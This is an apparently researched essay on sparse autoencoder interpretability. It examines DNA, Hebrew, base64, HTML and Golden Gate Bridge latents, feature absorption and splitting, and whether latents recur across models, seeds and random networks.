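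*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines the same first-letter task in other dictionaries. In some of the sparsest ones, the latents chosen for a letter were active on only 9% to 70% of its tokens, and no other latent made up for the tokens they missed.

### The risk in overruling a proxy

An investigator who can overrule the proxy can also explain away a latent's real failures. Even an honest investigator will get a biased result by rechecking only the disagreements, because each correction can only raise the latent's score. Suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens and the proxy labels 80 of them as DNA. The investigator checks the other 20, finds that 15 are DNA, and raises the specificity from 80% to 95%. If ten of the original 80 were just runs of capital A's, the true figure is 85%, but the investigator would miss this because they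 never rechecked those 80.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. They call retesting only the conflicting results "discrepant resolution". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against using this method to estimate a test's accuracy. Even with a perfect way to settle the conflicts, discrepant resolution can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. The FDA says an unbiased estimate also requires checking at least some cases where the tests agree.

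*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews the alternatives. One is to combine several tests, excluding the one under evaluation, by a rule fixed in advance. Another is to have a panel of experts decide each case.

A simple fixed rule could count any space or punctuation mark between two Hebrew letters as Hebrew. Recomputing the correlation on all the data with this amended proxy would show how much those characters had affected the original result. A second reader could also judge a random mixture of cases where the proxy and the latent agree or disagree, without knowing whether the latent was active.

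Latents do sometimes expose errors in the labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that appears to respond to ungrammatical text. The researchers tested it on CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences that activated the latent despite being labelled grammatical were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers then had three language models vote on 1,000 randomly chosen sentences, and the majority contradicted 25% of the labels. Measured against such votes, the latent was only about as accurate overall as the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences alone, it did considerably better than an ordinary classifier trained on those labels, so testing only those sentences would have overstated its accuracy.

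An independent source can provide a second check. *InterPLM* (2024) examines latents in a model trained on proteins, including one that responds to a short pattern called the Nudix motif. This latent activated strongly on one protein that has no Nudix motif listed in the Swiss-Prot database. However, the InterPro database's entry for the same gene does mention one, which supports the latent's response.

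In other cases, a review mostly supports the original labels. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) used DNA models to search 80 bacterial genomes for prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside a bacterium's own. The models flagged 305 regions that were absent from the reference annotation. The researchers reviewed every region by hand and judged 22 likely viral and 92 possibly viral. The other 191 showed only weak signs of a virus or looked like something else. Most of the flagged regions were real pieces of mobile DNA that resemble prophages, so the models were responding to a broader category than the intended one. A simple choice between "model right" and "label right" would have hidden this pattern, which the graded verdicts revealed.

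Bricken and colleagues don't describe a rule fixed in advance or a second reader for the DNA and Hebrew latents. They used a rater who didn't know which units were latents and which were neurons only in a separate study of typical latents. Their DNA grid includes both agreements and disagreements, so outsiders can check both. The ablation result for `'-` also doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the text. The account of the Hebrew latent has less support because it has no comparable grid and no correlation for an amended proxy. Bricken and colleagues also attribute most of the base64 latent's low correlation, 0.38, to its proxy. They set no value below which a correlation would count against a latent, so the correlations alone could not have shown that any of these latents had failed.

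## The base64 and HTML latents: one kind of text shared among several latents

Base64 is a way of writing binary data, such as an image attached to an email, as plain text. It cuts the data into groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 characters: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, + and /.

Latent A/1/2357 is the most active latent in its dictionary on base64 text. Bricken and colleagues found it quite specific to base64 at every activation level, and the tokens it promotes most are typical base64 fragments. But its correlation with their base64 proxy is only 0.38, about half the figure for Arabic script. If they thresholded the proxy at zero, as they did for Arabic, that correlation guarantees only that the latent's sensitivity is at least 14%.

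Bricken and colleagues mostly blame the proxy, which works like the one for DNA but accepts 64 characters instead of four. Hexadecimal, which writes numbers with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, uses only characters that base64 also uses. Suppose the token "3F" makes up one in 100,000 tokens. Random base64 would produce those two characters once in 4,096 tries, about 24 times as often, so the proxy counts "3F" as base64. The dictionary has a separate latent for hexadecimal, A/1/3817, and A/1/2357 should be inactive on hexadecimal text. But they give no correlation for a proxy that excludes hexadecimal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

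A/1/2357 also misses some real base64. In the published examples, it does not activate on single digits such as 2, 4, 7 and 9 in the middle of base64 strings. Even the neuron that matches the latent best, A/neurons/470, has a correlation of only 0.18 with it and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

### From one base64 latent to three

Other latents in the dictionary seem to cover the missing digits. The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, has a single latent (A/0/45) that seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three base64 latents, which together seem to cover the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this splitting. A latent for San Francisco split similarly in the later dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

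Two of the three latents divide base64 by character type, with A/1/2357 responding more to letters and A/1/2364 more to digits. They promote largely the same tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. This is because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so it would divide "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". The character after a single-digit token is therefore never a digit. In a random base64 string, 10 of the 64 possible next characters are digits, or about 16%. After a single-digit token that share falls to zero, and each of the other 54 characters becomes correspondingly more likely. The model can use this to improve its predictions even when the encoded data is random.

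The third latent, A/1/1544, at first followed no obvious rule. A clue came from the token `ICAgICAg`, on which it is especially active. In base64, the characters I, C, A and g stand for 8, 2, 0 and 32, which in six-bit binary are 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. Regrouped into eights, these 24 bits are 00100000 three times, which is three spaces in ASCII, the basic character code for English. The token repeats the four characters, so it encodes six spaces. This suggested that the latent responds to base64 that encodes plain ASCII text.

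To test the idea, Bricken and colleagues decoded the top examples for all three latents. Base64 decodes in groups of four characters, and an excerpt can start mid-group, so they chose the stretch of each example that gave the most printable characters. The examples for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decode to text, while none of the top examples for the other two did. Choosing the best stretch favours the hypothesis, since 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable and random data will sometimes yield a few in a row. But they treated all three latents alike, so this bias cannot easily explain the difference. The test covers only the strongest activations, so it doesn't show how often A/1/1544 is inactive on encoded text or active on other data.

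Separating the two kinds of string can help the model predict the next character. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit, so when base64 encodes ASCII text, the first three characters in each group of four can each take only 32 of the 64 values.

The three latents have similar decoder directions, as expected given their similar predictions. Their encoder directions are also similar, but less so, which helps each latent activate on a different subset of the strings. A researcher who compared only decoder directions could easily mistake the three for near-duplicates.

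### Whether larger dictionaries find the right pieces

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, and that a small dictionary summarises this set by merging similar features. On this view, A/0/45 is a fair summary and the later base64 latents are closer to the ideal features. But the splits in their own data do not form a neat tree, because some mathematics and physics latents in a larger dictionary combine parts of several latents from a smaller one.

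*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests the conjecture on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, by adding latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If a latent improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, it carries information that was missing. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now added twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents tended to improve the smaller dictionary's reconstruction. Many of the larger dictionary's other latents represent information the smaller one already had, but in finer detail.

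The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These parts resemble latents from smaller dictionaries, so a larger dictionary can combine concepts as well as divide them. The penalty on activity encourages this, because a dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while one with a "blue square" latent needs only one. The decomposition accounts for just 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, but it counts against the idea that splitting always moves towards the model's own basic units. The paper recommends choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

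### A loop of four latents for HTML

Latents can also share a kind of text by activating one after another. One latent promotes a token, and if the model writes that token, the token activates the next latent. In the simplest case, the token reactivates the same latent. For example, a base64 latent in the smallest dictionary promotes fragments such as `Qg` and `zA`, which keep it active.

Bricken and colleagues describe a loop of four latents for HTML, the markup language of web pages, in the same 512-latent dictionary. It runs as follows:

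1. A/0/20 is active on the bracket `<` that opens a tag, and promotes tag names such as `div`.
2. A/0/0 is active on the tag name and promotes the closing bracket `>`.
3. A third latent is active on the closing bracket and promotes line breaks and tabs.
4. A fourth is active on that white space and promotes a new opening bracket.

They give `<div>\n\t\t<span>` as typical of what the loop might generate, where `\n` is a line break and `\t` a tab. An investigation of A/0/0 alone could establish that it responds to tag names, but the alternation between tags and white space appears only when all four latents are considered together. The model learned to predict each next token in existing web pages, rather than learning the latents as a group, and the loop follows from the regular order of those pages.

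The account is simple partly because the dictionary is small. A/0/0 can also promote `href`, the word that introduces a link's address, but the four latents do not describe what happens next. Bricken and colleagues expect the same system to be much more complex in the dictionary with 4,096 latents, where these four will have split. The larger dictionary captures more of HTML, but a reader has many more latents to follow.

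### Absorption: gaps that follow no visible rule

The division of base64 into letters and digits is easy to describe once someone has noticed it. Chanin and colleagues found a similar division in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responds to words starting with a lowercase l and another to words starting with a capital L. They consider this harmless because both latents are easy to find and name.

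They use the term absorption for a more troublesome pattern, in which a latent seems to track a general concept but is off in arbitrary cases that a more specific latent has taken over. The latent for words starting with S that is off on "short" is their main example. By ordinary standards this latent, number 6510, looks sound. Its F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity, is 0.81 out of 1. Nothing in its activating examples would warn a reader about "short". (The Arabic-script latent's inactivity on the prefix "al-" looks much the same.)

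Latent 1085, which activates on "short" in place of latent 6510, has a decoder direction only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's. But it is about five times as active, so it contributes roughly the same amount in that direction.

Absorption follows from the penalty in the training formula. Let **s** be a direction for "starts with S" and **h** a direction for whatever else is particular to "short". Both have length one, and they are at right angles. At the word "short", the activations contain **s** + **h**. Two separate latents can reconstruct this sum with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent with the direction (**s** + **h**)/√2 can reconstruct it with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single latent has a lower penalty. The general latent must then stay off on "short", or it would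 add **s** a second time.

Chanin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, increasing absorption always lowers the sparsity penalty without harming the reconstruction. They also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, broader feature, the broader feature's latent switched off whenever the narrower feature was present. If the strength of the broader feature varied, its latent sometimes stayed on but much more weakly, for example at 0.22 instead of 1.00. Absorption also occurred in an autoencoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their activations.

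To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies a word's first letter from the model's activations. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for that letter were off. They counted a word as absorbed if ablating one other latent affected the model's spelling clearly more than ablating any other, and if that latent's direction was partly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. They consider it an underestimate because it leaves out words where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents together absorb the first-letter information.

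They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, across three model families, and found more of it in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer latents active at a time. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found the same trend in 2026, but its sparsest dictionaries had unfilled gaps, so a gap alone does not prove absorption.

### Later measurements and a partial remedy

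The original test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter information to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the word has little effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a revised version. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, the revision measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction, which allows comparisons across layers. The revised test no longer provides direct evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the suite also scores partial absorption, where the general latent activates, but more weakly than it should.

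Ordinary autoencoders score badly on this test. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports absorption scores of 36.3% and 33.1% for them at two layers of Gemma 2 2B. A type of transcoder scored 28.6% and 25.0%, but the spreads around all four averages were between 13 and 20 percentage points, so its advantage is uncertain.

A change in training has had a larger effect. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. A general latent among the first 2,048 can't stay inactive where a more specific later latent fires, because the smallest dictionary would then lack that information.

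They show the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. A latent in a 300-latent dictionary was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, its counterpart was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents had specific latents for names but also kept a general one that was still active on those names. In Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 latents active per token, the nested design had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the standard design. However, its reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance explained instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer.

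Bolik and colleagues note that nested training is now used in Gemma Scope 2, a widely used public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. The evidence that the method works still comes largely from tests on first letters, which are easy to check but may not be typical of other concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts and compares ordinary latents with units made of several directions each. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that most other scores in the SAEBench suite could not reliably separate similar autoencoders. That audit left out the absorption score because the score is meant to detect one particular fault. The gap between absorption scores of 0.05 and 0.49 is large, but much smaller differences deserve caution until someone has measured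 how noisy the score is.

Some newer work uses the word "absorption" for almost the reverse outcome, where a general latent replaces the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this saves more than it costs. Suppose that *k* related concepts are present at once, that each differs from their shared direction by an amount α, and that every active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost λ*k*. One shared latent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²*k*, so it is cheaper when

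$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three concepts, the threshold is 1.5α². In all 30 artificial settings tested, the switch came within 15% of the predicted point. A penalty that is too strong can therefore erase the distinctions that splitting reveals, so a coarse dictionary may have a single latent where the model has several concepts.

### What "the base64 latent" refers to

A missing general latent is a fault only if the model has the general concept. Chanin's 2026 audit raises the possibility that a human category such as "the letter L" is just "capital L or small l" inside the model. For "short", the ablations show that the model uses first-letter information that the main latent doesn't indicate. For base64, the difference between letters and digits affects what the model should predict next, so at least part of the split probably reflects a distinction the model makes.

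"The base64 latent" is a reasonable name for A/0/45 but a misleading one for A/1/2357 in the larger dictionary. "Letters in base64" would be better, though it is informative only alongside the names of A/1/2364 and A/1/1544. Someone screening text for base64 would have to watch all three latents, and Bricken and colleagues give no combined sensitivity or false-alarm rate for them. Larger dictionaries make this kind of split harder to notice. *SAEBench* found that they generally make individual latents more interpretable but can make whole concepts harder to isolate, unless the design is nested. Ablation is limited here, as it is for Arabic script, because removing A/1/2357 leaves two latents that promote many of the same tokens.

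## Whether the same latents appear in other models and in shuffled ones

Which latents a dictionary learns can depend on its size, as with the base64 latents, and on the random weights from which training starts. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for each closely studied latent in a second model, and took a match as support for the last of their five claims.

If a latent also appears in a second model that started from different weights, it is not an accident of one training run, so it probably reflects something the model uses. The second inference is weaker because both models learned from the same text, and a regular enough pattern in that text might produce matching latents even if neither model used it.

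### Matches between two one-layer models

Bricken and colleagues trained the matching autoencoders for models A and B on activations from different tokens. They compared latents by when they were active, as with the Arabic-script latent. They could not compare directions, because the neurons of two separately trained models do not correspond.

The DNA and Hebrew latents each have a correlation of 0.92 with their best match in the second model, and the base64 latent has a correlation of 0.85. These values are similar to the Arabic-script latent's. If two latents were either on or off and equally common, a correlation of 0.92 would mean that each was active on about 92% of the tokens that activated the other. The matches also promote the same kinds of token as the original latents.

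These correlations are far higher than the latents' correlations with their proxies, which are 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. If both Hebrew latents had a correlation of 0.55 with the proxy and differed from it independently, their correlation with each other would be about 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.30. It is actually 0.92, so most of their disagreement with the proxy must be shared, whether it is the proxy or the latents' name that is inaccurate.

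Across the whole dictionary, the median latent has a correlation of 0.72 with its best match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Each latent is matched against 4,096 candidates and each neuron against only 512, which favours the latents somewhat. But the best of a few thousand unrelated candidates could not reach a correlation near 0.7 over 41 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues suggest that latents without a good match may come from concepts that the two dictionaries split differently, or from real differences between the models.

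Similar units also appeared in less closely related models. Anthropic had earlier found single neurons for base64, hexadecimal and all-caps text in one-layer models with a different activation function. The base64 latent appeared so reliably that Bricken and colleagues used its presence to check whether a new autoencoder was working.

Neel Nanda's replication used a different one-layer model, with 2,048 neurons. He excluded very rare latents, and six of the first eight he examined seemed interpretable. His examples include a latent for title-case text, which Bricken and colleagues also found, and one for the phrase "and I".

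The apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues studied comes from a model with several layers. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues later extended the method to attention layers in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). These cases make it unlikely that readable latents occur only in one small model. They are weaker evidence that any particular latent recurs, since two latents named "title case" may be active on different tokens.

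### Whether matching latents have the same effect

Two latents can be active on the same tokens and still seem to do different things. The most extreme pair that Bricken and colleagues report is active on `pone`, an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation codes such as `@pone.0082392`. The two latents' activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated.

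The cause is the interference already described for Arabic script. Here the shared effect is on a single token, the full stop after `pone`, so chance patterns in the many much smaller weights can easily outweigh it.

Bricken and colleagues therefore used a measure that ignores most of the irrelevant weights. At each token, they multiplied the latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next, then compared these products across the two models. Latents with similar activations usually had similar products, which means they helped predict the same tokens. This supports inferring that models use the latents that recur across them, but only for a one-layer model, where logit weights capture nearly all of a latent's effect.

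Nanda found a direction that recurred in two autoencoders but had no apparent use. About 60% of the latents in the first autoencoder were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. He could not make sense of them, and removing them only lowered the reconstruction score from 92% to 91%. Their encoder weights nearly all pointed in the same direction, and a second autoencoder trained from a different random start learned almost exactly the same one. Nanda guessed that the direction reflected something real, but could not work out what.

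### The model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues tested how much of a dictionary the text alone could produce by randomly shuffling the entries within each of model A's weight matrices and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the same weights but destroys their learned arrangement. The shuffled model still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activity, so its activations still contain structure that an autoencoder can learn.

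Many of the resulting latents activated on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than token frequencies alone would.

A latent for the token "span" would be weak evidence that the model had learned anything, however often it recurred. The DNA latent is stronger evidence because it is active on many different tokens, and there is no obvious reason for those tokens to share a direction in a shuffled model. The comparison with shuffled models covers only what activates the latents, because these models predict text so badly that we would learn nothing useful from ablating their latents.

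### Random networks with many layers

The contrast is less clear in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on public language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies that had random weights. As a further control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, drawing new noise every time a token appeared.

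They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model write a description of each from its activating examples. The language model then used each description to judge whether the latent activated on tokens marked in a text. In the largest model tested, descriptions of latents from the trained and random versions scored about the same, while those from the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with the 2023 result for a one-layer model.

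A short calculation shows how a random network could produce readable latents. Suppose that the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of word-like parts, **x** = **Dz** + noise, where the columns of **D** are directions and **z** says which parts are present. A random weight matrix **W** turns this into

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}=(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{W}\,\text{noise}$$

The same few parts are still present, though their directions have changed, so an autoencoder may recover them even if the network has learned nothing. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers with non-linear steps can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect explains the language-model results.

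Still, the latents in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. But their result makes it hard to infer learned computation from a good description alone.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a related problem in trained models when the autoencoder is partly random. In one test, every decoder direction stayed fixed at its random starting value while the encoder learned. For concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text, the single best latent identified the concept with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a fully trained autoencoder. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. A second autoencoder with its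 own fixed random directions could score just as well without sharing those directions, so a good score on this test doesn't show that the same latents recur.

### New dictionaries for the same model

Bricken and colleagues changed both the model and the autoencoder. A simpler test keeps the model and data fixed and changes only the autoencoder's random start, or seed. Because the neurons are the same, researchers can compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

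Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared in a dictionary of 32,768 latents for a small Pythia model, and 30% in one of 131,072 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

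Some unshared latents were still meaningful. One seemed to activate on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary activated on fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a missing counterpart does not show that a latent's name is wrong.

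These low figures don't necessarily contradict the good matches of 2023, because both the dictionaries and the measures differ. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. They also found less in TopK autoencoders than in the older kind that Bricken and colleagues used. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest latents at each token, while the older kind penalizes activity. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of latents matched across seeds in a dictionary of just 15. The 2023 figure of 0.72 is a median correlation between activations, whereas the low figures are shares of latents that passed a test on directions.

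Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. With an older kind of autoencoder that had about as many latents active at a time, 81% were stable and 0.3% unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

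Removing stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable latents being active less often. Descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. Longer training reduced the proportion of unstable latents, but that proportion levelled off at about 8%.

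Part of the instability seems to arise because many pairs of directions can describe the same plane equally well, and two training runs may learn different pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in one such plane. The autoencoders repeatedly recovered the other 80. Latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries recovered the same plane. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs also occupied much the same region. An unstable latent can therefore describe something real, even if there are other reasonable ways to divide it up.

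The same team also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, even though automatic descriptions could still score well. If the text alone made latents recur, the random model should have had many stable latents too. This is the best evidence against the text-only explanation, because it directly compares recurrence in trained and untrained networks. However, the test covers only one small model, and it matches latents between dictionaries trained on the same network, not on two separately trained networks.

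### What counts as the same latent

Every figure for recurrence depends on a definition of "similar". Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together. Both can happen even when the dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If the model's output depends linearly on the activations, the similarity of two latents' effects is

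$$\text{similarity of effect}=\text{similarity of activation}\times\cos(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_j,\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_k)$$

where **J** converts a direction into a change in the output. Because a cosine is never above 1, latents that are rarely active together cannot have similar effects across a body of text. But latents that are always active together may still have different effects. This is why Bricken and colleagues needed a separate check of effects for pairs such as the PLOS ONE latents.

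Whether a latent reappears also depends on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a close match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction at 50 million was already close to that of the full dictionary. Even at 5 million tokens, 67% passed a looser test, which required only that encoder and decoder matching give the same partner. Some partners found this way had quite different meanings. In another design, for example, a latent for medical words was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code.

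Other results suggest that many latents are more stable than the seed experiments imply. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the paper's theory predicts.

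Peng and colleagues also found cases where splitting reversed. A latent for texts starting with "a" became less reliable as dictionaries grew, then recovered in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when they let more latents be active in the smaller dictionaries, so at least some splitting may come from too strict a limit on how many latents can be active.

### What one match is worth

Bricken and colleagues had only one second model. A match in it is good evidence that a latent is not a fluke, but much weaker evidence that nearly every run would find it. The GPT-2 figures give a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. A GPT-2 latent recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. By Bayes' rule, seeing it in one other dictionary would cut the chance that it is unstable from about 10% to less than 1%, but would raise the chance that it is stable only from 52% to between 66%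 and 70%.

There is therefore good evidence that the Arabic-script, DNA, Hebrew and base64 latents are not accidents of one run. Their correlations with their counterparts are above the median, they come from a small dictionary of the more repeatable kind, and even their departures from the proxies seem to recur. For base64, similar neurons also appear in models of a different design. The later random-network results do not overturn this conclusion, because they mainly concern descriptions and scores, and the four latents are not tied to single tokens.

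The claim that the models use these latents depends on the tests of their effects. A match between models is not enough, because Nanda found a direction that recurs but appears to be useless. The evidence is strongest where ablating a latent makes the model worse at predicting the kind of text the latent is named for, as it does for Arabic script and DNA.

Much less evidence supports the stronger claim that each recurring latent is one of the model's own basic units. The base64 latent recurs in another dictionary of the same size, but in a dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent covers all three kinds of base64 string. Two runs with the same settings can divide the text in the same way even if a different setting would change that division.

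## The Golden Gate Bridge latent: what it responds to

Latent 34M/31164353 in Claude 3 Sonnet concerns a single landmark, whereas the latents for Arabic script, DNA, Hebrew and base64 come from a one-layer model and each concern a kind of text that a program can recognise. Templeton and colleagues call it the Golden Gate Bridge latent because the texts that activate it most strongly mention the bridge. In one, a traveller hopes to see the bridge before sunset. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement for the general public, describes a combination of neurons that activates at a mention or a picture of the bridge.

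The examples that activate the latent most strongly aren't enough to justify that description, because they don't show what activates it weakly or which mentions of the bridge fail to activate it.

### A language model as the judge

The character-based proxies that Bricken and colleagues used would not work for this latent, because no set of characters is specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. A program could search for the bridge's English name, but it would miss a later mention of "the bridge", 金門大橋 in a Chinese text, and any description that doesn't name it. If the latent were active in those places, the program would wrongly count those activations as false alarms.

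Templeton and colleagues therefore asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to grade roughly 1,000 of the latent's activations, which they drew from the dictionary's training data. Opus judged how well the proposed name fitted the text around each active token, on a scale with four levels:

- **3:** The name cleanly identifies the activating text.
- **2:** The name is only loosely related to the activating text, or is related to the context near it.
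- **1:** The name is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the activating text.
- **0:** The name is irrelevant to the whole context, compared with ordinary internet text.

This scale allows partial credit. A passage about Alcatraz, the island prison in San Francisco Bay, could get a 1 or a 2, whereas a yes-or-no proxy would count it as an error. But the grades depend on Opus, which may miss a connection or accept a weak one. The researchers checked some examples by hand and found that Opus generally graded them correctly, but they give no error rate. As with the apostrophe latent, a poor result may also mean that the latent was badly named.

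### Strong and weak activations

Opus judged all the strongly activating texts to be highly consistent with the name. At weaker activations the grades fall, and the texts include related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues offer five possible explanations without choosing among them:

- The strength of the activation may represent Sonnet's confidence that the bridge is present. Weak activity would then fall on ambiguous text, such as a story that mentions a bridge before it names the city.
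- The latent may be strongly active on central examples of the concept and weakly active on related ideas. It does seem to be weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.
- The autoencoder may fail to separate concepts that Sonnet keeps apart. A better autoencoder would then remove some of the weak activity.
- Directions inside Sonnet may overlap, so that Sonnet itself cannot represent the bridge on exactly the right texts. A better autoencoder would not cure this.
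- The name may be slightly wrong, with the mismatch showing mainly at low activations.

Overlap between directions could make the bridge latent activate weakly on a related landmark. Suppose the directions for Alcatraz and the bridge have a cosine similarity of 0.3 (an invented figure). A text that moves Sonnet's activations 10 units along the Alcatraz direction then also moves them 3 units along the bridge direction. Unless the encoder cancels those 3 units, the bridge latent activates weakly.

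A latent may also activate weakly on text that is only loosely related to its concept. Another latent, 1M/3, responds to transit infrastructure such as trains, ferries and tunnels. It also activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues take this as a sign that weak activations are often still related to the latent's name. The connection between a tunnel and a through-hole is easy to see once suggested, but readers who look for such connections after the fact can find them in many texts.

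### The latents around it

The latent's decoder direction is further evidence about its name. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents with similar directions and found ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Anthropic's summary for general readers also lists latents for Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County have less similar directions, and latents for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are less similar still.

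These neighbours fit the latent's name and help to clarify what it represents. If it mainly represented suspension bridges, its closest neighbours should include other bridges. The closest ones in the published lists mostly relate to the Golden Gate Bridge's location, and the more distant ones relate to other tourist attractions. However, the lists include only selected neighbours, so they can't rule out an equally close latent for another bridge.

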